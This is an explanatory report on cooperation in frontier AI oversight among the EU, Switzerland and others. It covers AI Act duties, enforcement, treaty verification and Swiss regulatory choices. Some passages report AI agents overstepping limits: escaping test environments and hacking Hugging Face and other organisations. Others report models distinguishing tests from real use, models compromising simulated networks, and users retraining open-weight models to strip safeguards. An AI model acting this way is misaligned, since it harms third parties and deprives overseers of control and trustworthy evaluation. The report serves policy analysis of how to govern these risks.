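# International cooperation on frontier AI oversight between the EU, Switzerland and other jurisdictions

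## What does frontier AI oversight involve, and what counts as cooperation?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop these models, and people use them almost everywhere. Public authorities oversee frontier AI by setting duties for developers, obtaining information, testing models, receiving incident reports and enforcing the rules. The European Union has written such duties into law. Switzerland, which is not an EU member, will host an international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Both rely heavily on models from elsewhere, which makes it important that authorities in different countries can cooperate on oversight.

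### Frontier models and training compute

A general-purpose model can write text, produce images, program and do much else, whereas older software did one job. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes how developers make such a model. They collect a very large amount of data and, if it is text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words). A computer then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, until the model's predictions improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

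The arithmetic that all this takes is the model's training compute. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common estimate is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. For every token the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives an example that PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

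6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

That agrees with the Commission's figure and is less than a hundredth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's extra duties for the most capable models begin.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines also allow compute to be estimated from the chips a developer used and how long they ran. Another of the guidelines' examples, a model with only 1 billion parameters, took 370,000 hours of chip time and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, almost nine times as much compute as the larger model above. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to compute. The hardware method is also useful to an authority that doubts a developer's figure, because inspectors can count chips and data centres.

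Compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues observe that recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after initial training and from letting them compute for longer when they answer, and the formula misses much of that. Developers can also pass on some of a large model's ability by training a small model on its answers, using relatively little compute. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a group led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no compute threshold. EU law uses both approaches. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* explains that the legal category rests on capabilities that match those of the most advanced models, and that high compute creates a presumption that a model has them.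 States that want common rules would have to agree early on how to define frontier AI. A compute threshold is easy to check but goes out of date, while a capability definition is more closely tied to the danger but requires testing.

### The five tasks of oversight

Setting duties is mostly the legislator's job. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires developers above the compute threshold to assess and reduce the risks of their models. The Act also helps authorities obtain information. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of expecting that it will, and must explain how they estimated the compute. Authorities can also test models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, does this by, for example, directing a model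 to break into a simulated company network.

Authorities learn from incident reports what has gone wrong in practice. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Finally, enforcement is the power to act when a developer ignores its duties. Under the AI Act, the Commission can order changes and impose fines.

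Many authorities do only some of this. The UK institute tests models but neither approves nor bans them, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes, and its staff say in AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that they do not wish to mandate requirements. The World Internet Conference group compared 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. It found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, and that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. As a desk study, it may miss work that authorities do not publicise. The gap still matters because the tasks depend on one another. A duty to keep dangerous capabilities in check is hard to enforce if nobody can measure them, and Bengio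 and colleagues report that measurement has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

### Why one country cannot do the work alone

Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can pay that, and they are based in few countries. Everyone else depends on the goodwill of those companies and their governments. Britain has no major developer of its own, and its access came into doubt in September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. Earlier that month, Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its model Mythos 5.1. In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan,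 announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This access rests on voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and Narayan said that a country in Britain's position must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The US government has the access that Britain had to ask for, but its oversight might not be enough for everyone else. It has no such hold over Chinese developers, whose models people use far outside China, and it would not necessarily look for the failures that matter to other countries. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. A model running in a data centre in one country answers users in most others, in their own languages. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which chatbots were more likely to act harmfully in languages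 that were scarce in their training data, a problem that a tester working only in English would miss.

Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Researchers and poorer countries can study and adapt these open-weight models without paying for a training run. But developers cannot recall the weights after release, because deleting them from a website leaves other copies in place. Users can retrain the models to remove their safeguards, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models altered for this purpose. Users also don't have to go through a company's server, so there is no central point from which to monitor use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats the misuse of such models as a shared international concern.

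How much any of this matters depends on what the models can do, and the UK institute's 2026 hacking tests give some idea. In the spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the network was small and weakly defended. So the institute built harder ones. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

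The prediction was wrong. On 1 December the institute announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had done so in all 11 of its runs that finished (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

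This result does not prove that AI can break into any well-guarded company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution: the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers had intended. These conditions do not explain the pace as easily, and the fact that safeguards were off is little reassurance where users can remove them.

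The AI Security Institute has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability. It found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from Chinese developers, roughly level with closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Nobody has yet shown that the same lag holds for attacks of the Zero Energy kind. If it does, people will be able to download a model with that ability between January and April 2027, and a government that had supervised OpenAI perfectly would have gained only a few months.

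### Five levels of cooperation

States can share the work of oversight to very different degrees. The table lists forms of cooperation from weakest to strongest, based on how much a state binds itself.

| Level | What states do | What a state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Ministers and officials meet and compare views | Little beyond time and some freedom in what it says publicly |
| Exchange of information | Authorities pass on test results, incident reports and warnings | Secrecy, including some secrets of its own companies |
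| Joint testing | Testers from several states examine the same model by agreed methods | The exclusive first look at a model, and sole control over how to test it |
| Recognition of assessments | One authority accepts another's assessment instead of repeating it | Its own separate verdict on the model |
| Binding treaty with verification | States accept legal limits and let others check that they keep them | Freedom to act alone, and some secrecy about chips, data centres and training |

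Dialogue takes little commitment, but it can produce concrete results. Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at their first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. Exchanging information is harder, because an authority usually holds company secrets on condition that it keeps them confidential, and it needs a legal basis to share them with a foreign counterpart. Joint testing raises the question of who gets access first. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked for American officials to see the models before their partners did.

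Recognition requires a different kind of trust. Switzerland and the EU recognise each other's certificates for many industrial products, which works because both apply equivalent requirements. An authority that recognised a foreign assessment of a frontier model would be relying on tests it had not run, while methods for testing such models are still in dispute. The World Internet Conference group asks for evaluations that others can compare, interpret and review, and recognition seems to need at least that.

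A treaty also raises the problem of cheating. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because limiting it alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage. A treaty therefore needs verification, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Inspectors who learn enough to detect a violation may also learn how a rival builds its models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) therefore calls it a central research problem to show compliance while revealing as little as possible.

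Some proposals assume that states need to move through these levels in roughly this order. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts with voluntary exchanges of information between the United States and China and reaches a formal agreement in its fourth stage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts with shared evaluations, followed by a network of testing institutes and then trial inspections of data centres. *Against racing to AGI*, by contrast, treats many kinds of cooperation as largely independent of each other.

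The history of nuclear arms control fits the looser view better. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recalls that in 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic methods for checking a 1974 treaty on underground explosions. It also cites the worldwide network of more than 330 facilities for detecting nuclear tests. That network operates today, although the treaty it was built to verify, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, has never entered into force. Rivals can evidently build the means of verification before they agree to be bound, and an AI agreement might also begin with verification.

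### Three tests of an arrangement

The levels rank arrangements by how much they require of a state, which is a poor measure of usefulness. A strict treaty among countries without AI developers would bind its members, but there would be no developers for it to oversee. Three questions are a better guide to what an arrangement achieves.

It matters whether the developers' home states take part. Other governments have some leverage, mainly the threat to close their markets, which is considerable for a market as large as the EU's. But inspectors need authority under local law to enter a laboratory or data centre.

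Oversight depends partly on whether authorities get information that is not public. Bengio and colleagues find that outsiders know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate the most advanced models, and least about systems that companies use only internally. The UK institute reported in October 2026 that risks now emerge earlier, during development. An authority that reads only what companies publish at release will learn of such risks late, if at all.

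Another question is whether a breach has consequences. *Against racing to AGI* distinguishes verification, which lets a state see what others are doing, from enforcement, which imposes consequences on them for breaking the rules. A fine is one possible consequence, and losing a market or recognition abroad might matter as much. Britain's testing agreements do well on the second question, at least while access lasts, but badly on this one. They are voluntary, so a developer that stops sharing its models with the institute faces no penalty.

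## How far does EU oversight reach beyond the EU?

The EU, unlike Britain, can penalise a developer that does not cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to fine any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. It is less clear how much the Commission can find out about a laboratory in California. Its first serious attempt to do so concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

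### From the EU market to a developer abroad

Under Article 2, the Act applies to every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is located. The same rule covers providers in California, Zurich and Hangzhou, all in third countries, the EU's legal term for states outside it.

"Placing on the market" means first supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. This covers a Californian company that sells subscriptions to Europeans and a company in Hangzhou that lets them download its model for free as part of its business, but not a Zurich company that offers its model only in Switzerland. Article 2 has a separate rule for AI systems, the products built on models. A provider abroad has duties if people use its system's output in the EU, so a Zurich company that runs a system on Swiss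 servers and sends the results to a client in Munich may come under the Act. These duties differ from those for frontier models.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and the most important one postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delay is 12 or 16 months, and the EU rolled back nothing already in force. The duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, remain in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

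Article 53 lists the duties of providers of all general-purpose models. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give that documentation to the AI Office on request. It must tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

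Article 54 also requires a developer outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before entering the EU market. The representative checks that the required documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. A representative who has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. This gives the AI Office a contact and a set of documents in the EU, but the developer's engineers and computers remain abroad.

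Article 51 sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. At an estimated six operations per parameter per training token, a model with 100 billion parameters passes this threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to convince the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. It can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

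Providers of these models have four extra duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks. The Commission's guidance names the systemic risks, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*: biological attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Article 55 refers to risks "at Union level", so it does not directly protect people in Switzerland or Brazil, but they still benefit if a developer makes its model less useful for building a biological weapon.

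Open-source models get some relief, which ends when a model carries systemic risk:

| Model on the EU market | Technical documentation | Copyright policy and training summary | EU representative (developers abroad) | Extra duties under Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, without systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open-source, without systemic risk | No | Yes | No | No |
| With systemic risk, closed or open-source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

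### The Code of Practice

These articles are short. Article 55, for example, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" without defining "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published by the EU on 10 July 2025, is meant to fill in the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for developers of models with systemic risk. The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

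In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signing the Code is voluntary and doesn't change a developer's legal duties, only how it proves that it meets them. A signatory may rely on the Code as evidence until a European technical standard is available. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of compliance, each of which the Commission must then assess. So Meta, which did not sign, has the same duties as Google but probably has more to explain. Signing does not guarantee good conduct either, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed.

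### What the Commission has done with its powers

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Commission's mildest power is to request information under Article 91. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could "in extreme cases" restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern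 mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this threat new in connection with actual incidents.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The percentage gives the higher limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, even if it earned little of that in Europe. This gives the Commission more leverage over large foreign companies than it would have if fines were based on European sales.

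The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and about 20 companies had received questions on copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, but AWP gives that figure as the total for all requests, which fits Virkkunen's numbers better.

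Lawyers disagree about how binding these requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding and dates them 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers and who saw the process up close, gives the date as 24 August and the title as "Simple request for information" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The title matters because the Act has two kinds of request for AI systems: simple requests, which nobody has to answer, and stricter requests made by formal decision. Mondaq does not describe the same distinction for models. Ignoring even a simple request would be risky for a developer, since Article 53 obliges it to cooperate with the Commission as necessary.

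The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic arose from incidents that summer. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's Claude had got into the systems of three organisations. Commission officials were already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers began, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

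More specific questions followed on 6 November. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The replies came on 24 November, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports.

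In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. It reported that a spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. Four months after the powers began, the Commission had asked many questions but had not fined either company. Virkkunen says that requests always come first, and four months is not long for a case of this kind. But nobody yet knows whether the stronger powers work against a developer that resists.

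### Tests and models that stay inside a company

The case against OpenAI and Anthropic could fail because Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue the Act does not apply because the agents escaped during tests.

The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything that happens in a laboratory were exempt. Bloomberg's sources suggest this argument, under which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then examine how well the companies had assessed the danger, and the escape would be evidence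 that they had done it badly.

Whether the exclusion applies seems to depend largely on which model escaped, because it covers only tests that come before market entry. The Next Web identifies one of the OpenAI models as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship, which developers were already comparing with rivals on a public leaderboard in July. If Sol was on sale in the EU when the test took place, OpenAI could hardly claim that the test came before release. The defence is much stronger for a model that no European customer could use. Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not say which model versions are available in the EU.

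The exclusion also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but this seems to give the Commission a weaker argument than Article 55 does. Although the agents affected the real world, the Act associates such testing with a plan that sets out its objectives, place and duration, and an accidental escape has no such plan.

Even the duty to report incidents has uncertain limits. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a software company could count as serious harm to property, as a breach of data protection law if the agents took personal data, or as neither. A developer that read the definition narrowly might not report an event that other governments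 would want to know about.

Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act's rules can cover a model that a company uses but never releases. They apply if the model is used in processes essential for offering a product or service to others, or if its use affects people's rights in the EU. A developer would have a hard time claiming that an unreleased model is internal if it answers European customers' requests behind the scenes. If the same model only designs experiments for its successor in California, the Act probably does not apply. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These gaps are serious because the UK institute has found that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

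### Do EU rules become world rules?

Market incentives may extend the influence of EU rules beyond their legal reach. In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford described how companies adopt EU rules worldwide because they want to sell in the EU and find one standard cheaper than two. She called this the "Brussels effect". In her account, it requires a large market and other conditions, including that a company cannot sensibly make one version of its product for the EU and another for everyone else.

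EU rules on how developers build and test frontier models are likely to spread much further beyond the EU than rules on who may use them. Training costs so much that a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for Europe, and what it learns from a safety evaluation carried out for the AI Office applies to the model everywhere. But a company can easily restrict access in Europe alone by blocking users, switching off a feature or releasing a model there later.

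There is some evidence that EU oversight has effects beyond the EU. Anthropic announced that future Claude models will watermark their text to comply with the Act, and OpenAI publishes summaries of its training data, according to *Europe's AI Act gets real* (Axios, 2026). The summaries are as useful to a copyright holder in Zurich or Toronto as to one in Paris. Meta, which had refused to sign the Code, said in July that it would adopt transparency and watermarking tools and work with the AI Office. But these examples involve labels and documents, which are easy to provide. None shows a developer postponing a release or strengthening its safeguards in the United States because of Article 55.

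Companies have also delayed or withheld models in the EU. Google launched its chatbot Bard there in July 2023, almost four months after the United States and Britain. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release an image-handling version of its Llama model in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Its April 2025 licence for Llama 4 still denied companies based in the EU the right to use the model. These cases show that developers can release models elsewhere without releasing them in the EU at the same time, or at all. They are weak evidence about the AI Act, since both disputes were mainly about personal data and started before the Act's duties for models applied.

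In 2026, American policy sometimes limited the EU's reach. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reported that US export controls led to the withdrawal of an Anthropic model based on Mythos because of its cyber capabilities. Mythos 5.1 also stayed in the United States at first. The Brussels effect depends on a company being free to enter the EU market and wanting to. If the company's own government stops it, the size of the market makes no difference, and the EU has neither the product nor a provider to supervise.

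Carrying out the threat to close the market would also hurt the EU. European companies use American and Chinese models and have few European alternatives apart from Mistral. Virkkunen calls faster development of European models the most important task, so that Europe does not depend on foreign ones. Developers know that if the Commission recalled a leading model, European businesses would lose a tool they use. The threat is probably most credible when a single model has a demonstrated defect and its customers could switch to a rival.

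A Commission recall would also cover only the EU market, so Swiss customers could go on using the model unless the developer withdrew it everywhere or the Swiss authorities acted too. A fix is more likely than a ban to spread beyond the EU through the Brussels effect, because a developer that had corrected the model for the EU would have little reason to sell the faulty version elsewhere.

### Evidence abroad and a small office

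Almost everything the Commission would want to examine in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases is outside the EU, including the staff who ran the tests and the records of what the agents did. EU officials have no right to search an office in San Francisco, so they depend on what the companies send them and on the threat of fines to deter misleading answers.

That fear does not help if the company does not know what happened either. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that the EU heard of the Hugging Face attack from "a corporate blog". A written request can only obtain what the developer already knows, but an investigator with access to the logs might discover what the developer had missed.

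The AI Office and its outside evaluators also struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos, according to The Next Web, and the Commission has promised a plan for structured access. Foreign authorities could help with evidence. Virkkunen pointed out that several US states are investigating the incidents, and the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries under suitable agreements. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, as Mätzler notes. An employee in California, for example, could use it to give the AI Office information it had not obtained through an official request.

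The AI Office would then need people to assess what it receives. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when the powers began. The safety group has about ten companies, so the unit had fewer than four people per company, and each company may have several models to check for four kinds of risk. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the Office, so the unit may have more staff now.

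The Commission also uses outside experts. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises the Office on testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The panel held its second regular meeting, and the first in person, on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. An advisory panel that meets occasionally can warn the Office about a model, but it cannot replace permanent staff who run tests.

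Virkkunen says that developers must have outside experts test very capable models, and the August requests came with guidance on how to do this. This saves the Office work, but the Office then relies on evaluators whom the developers choose, so it needs enough skilled staff to notice a poor evaluation.

With so few people, the Commission has to choose what to enforce first. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Euronews that it should not devote all its enforcement resources to cyberattacks and loss of control, and should also consider fundamental rights and risks to society. Her worry is understandable after a summer in which AI agents escaped, but so far about twice as many companies have received questions about copyright as about safety.

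## What has Switzerland chosen, and does it cover frontier models?

Switzerland has no counterpart to the EU's AI Office and no general law on AI. On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, decided to ratify the AI Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe has 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Swiss law has to change before ratification, and the government has not yet published a draft. Nothing the government has announced so far would give a Swiss authority powers over OpenAI or Anthropic like those the European Commission now has.

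### The options in the 2025 overview

In November 2023 the Federal Council asked its officials how Switzerland could regulate AI. The Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) and the foreign ministry responded with the *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025). It sets three aims for any Swiss rules: to strengthen the country as a place for innovation, protect fundamental rights (including economic freedom) and increase public trust in AI. It then describes three approaches, each going further than the last, with two versions of the middle one.

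| Approach | What Switzerland would do | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | Adapt individual laws where a sector needs it, without ratifying the Convention | Existing authorities, each in its own sector |
| Ratify, minimum version | Set lighter duties for companies than for the state, and perhaps require risk assessments only from public bodies and a few companies | Existing authorities, which could for example investigate but not issue orders or penalties |
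| Ratify, more extensive version | Set similarly extensive duties for companies and the state | Authorities that might also issue orders and penalties |
| Ratify and follow the AI Act | Also sort AI systems into the EU's risk levels, with duties for those who provide and use them | New or expanded authorities for the product rules |

Continuing as before would probably have cost the least, but OFCOM expected it to lead to gaps and contradictions on matters that every sector shares, such as how to explain a decision made by software. Many federal agencies seem to have agreed. Of the 66 that OFCOM surveyed, 41 answered, and 80% of those saw a place for rules across sectors.

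Following the AI Act would have given Swiss companies the same rules at home as in their largest export market. It would also have regulated AI in Switzerland almost as heavily as in an EU member state, even for systems sold only at home. OFCOM cited EU estimates that compliance could cost up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, with conformity assessments adding another 2–5%. Adopting the same rules would not have been enough to open the EU market, because the two sides would also have had to extend the MRA, their agreement on recognising each other's product assessments.

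Companies' views differed, but many feared bureaucracy. Some asked the government to avoid a "Swiss finish", meaning Swiss rules that differ from the EU's or go beyond them.

OFCOM designed none of these options with frontier models in mind. The overview excludes security, and the legal analysis behind it stops at August 2024. It discusses general-purpose models in a few sentences, with GPT-4 as the example, and notes that they carry more risks. Even the approach closest to the AI Act, as OFCOM outlines it, copies the Act's risk levels for AI systems but includes no separate duties for models with systemic risk. The Federal Council therefore did not examine and reject frontier oversight, since the document on which it based its decision hardly covered the question.

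### The decision and the delay

The Federal Council chose the middle approach. Switzerland will ratify the Convention and make any necessary legal changes sector by sector as far as possible. According to Swissinfo's *Bundesrat will KI-Konventionen des Europarates übernehmen*, general rules will cover only areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Voluntary measures, including industry codes and company declarations, will supplement the law. The preference for sector rules suggests something near the minimum version, but this depends on the draft.

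Ratification also suited Switzerland's earlier role as chair of the Convention negotiations, in which 57 countries took part. OFCOM argued that joining would show the public that the government took the risks seriously. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti, whose department includes OFCOM, signed the treaty in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025, as *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* records.

The justice ministry was supposed to have a draft law ready for consultation by the end of 2026. OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 28 October, now gives spring 2027 as the consultation date. In a consultation, the government invites cantons, parties and interested organisations to comment on a draft before it sends a bill to parliament. After parliament votes, citizens can demand a referendum on ratification.

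A delay of a few months matters less than the time the remaining steps will take. A bill on communication platforms and search engines gives an idea of the pace. According to Swissinfo's *Bundesrat will bei Social-Media-Regulierung Jugendschutz ausbauen*, its consultation closed in February 2026 and the government wants to have it ready for parliament by the end of June 2027, about 16 months later. If the AI bill took as long after a consultation that ended in summer 2027, it would reach parliament around the end of 2028. The platform bill has been unusually contentious, so the AI bill may move faster, but ratification before 2029 looks unlikely.

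On the day it published the new date, OFCOM also presented the first results of the voluntary strand, a survey and a guide. The survey covers what federal agencies are doing about AI in sectors such as transport, energy, health and the media. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) describes it as an inventory of where authorities use AI and where risks exist. The guide helps associations and companies write their own codes of conduct, with sample text at three levels of detail. Both may be useful to a hospital or newspaper introducing AI, but neither is binding.

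OFCOM also listed the subjects of the draft law: transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The list that Swissinfo reported in February 2025 did not include risk assessment. The Convention requires risk assessment and Swiss law has only scattered rules on it, so its inclusion doesn't show that the government has turned its attention to frontier models.

### What the AI Convention requires

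The Convention covers AI systems throughout their life cycle. Article 2 defines these broadly, as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. That includes a chatbot built on a frontier model. But the Convention has no separate category for the most capable models and no compute threshold. The law firm Homburger points out that it regulates only those aspects of AI that affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

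The Convention binds the states that join, and each must put it into effect through its own law. Under Article 3, its rules apply directly to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other companies, states can apply the same rules or take other suitable measures, and they must set out in a declaration what they intend to do. The rules would therefore apply directly to a public hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to treat first, but Switzerland could choose either option for a Californian company that sells chatbot subscriptions to Swiss consumers.

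OFCOM concludes that self-regulation by companies alone would not satisfy the Convention, which limits Switzerland's choice. But it also finds that in Switzerland the Convention would apply to private companies only where fundamental rights have effects between private parties. Such rights normally protect people against the state. The right to equal pay for men and women is an exception because it also binds private employers. The Convention would therefore clearly cover recruitment software that offers women lower salaries, but it is much less clear that it would cover a model that helps someone attack a power station, even though the attack could kill people.

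Article 16 is the part of the Convention closest to the EU's duties for frontier developers. It requires states to have a framework for assessing and managing the risks and effects of AI systems, with stricter measures where harm is more likely or more severe. States must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but the Convention itself bans nothing. Article 55 of the AI Act places its duties on the developer, whereas a state could meet Article 16 without requiring any developer to test a model, secure it or report an incident.

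OFCOM compared the Convention with Swiss law article by article. Swiss law already seems to meet the articles on democratic processes (Article 5) and public consultation (Article 19). It falls short on transparency (Article 8), safe innovation (Article 13), and legal remedies and procedural safeguards (Articles 14 and 15). Switzerland would have to create new legal bases for Article 16 and for Article 26, which requires effective oversight of compliance with the Convention.

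The Convention's exemptions leave out much of what matters most in frontier oversight. It does not cover national defence. States may choose whether to apply it to national security, though their existing human rights obligations still apply. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

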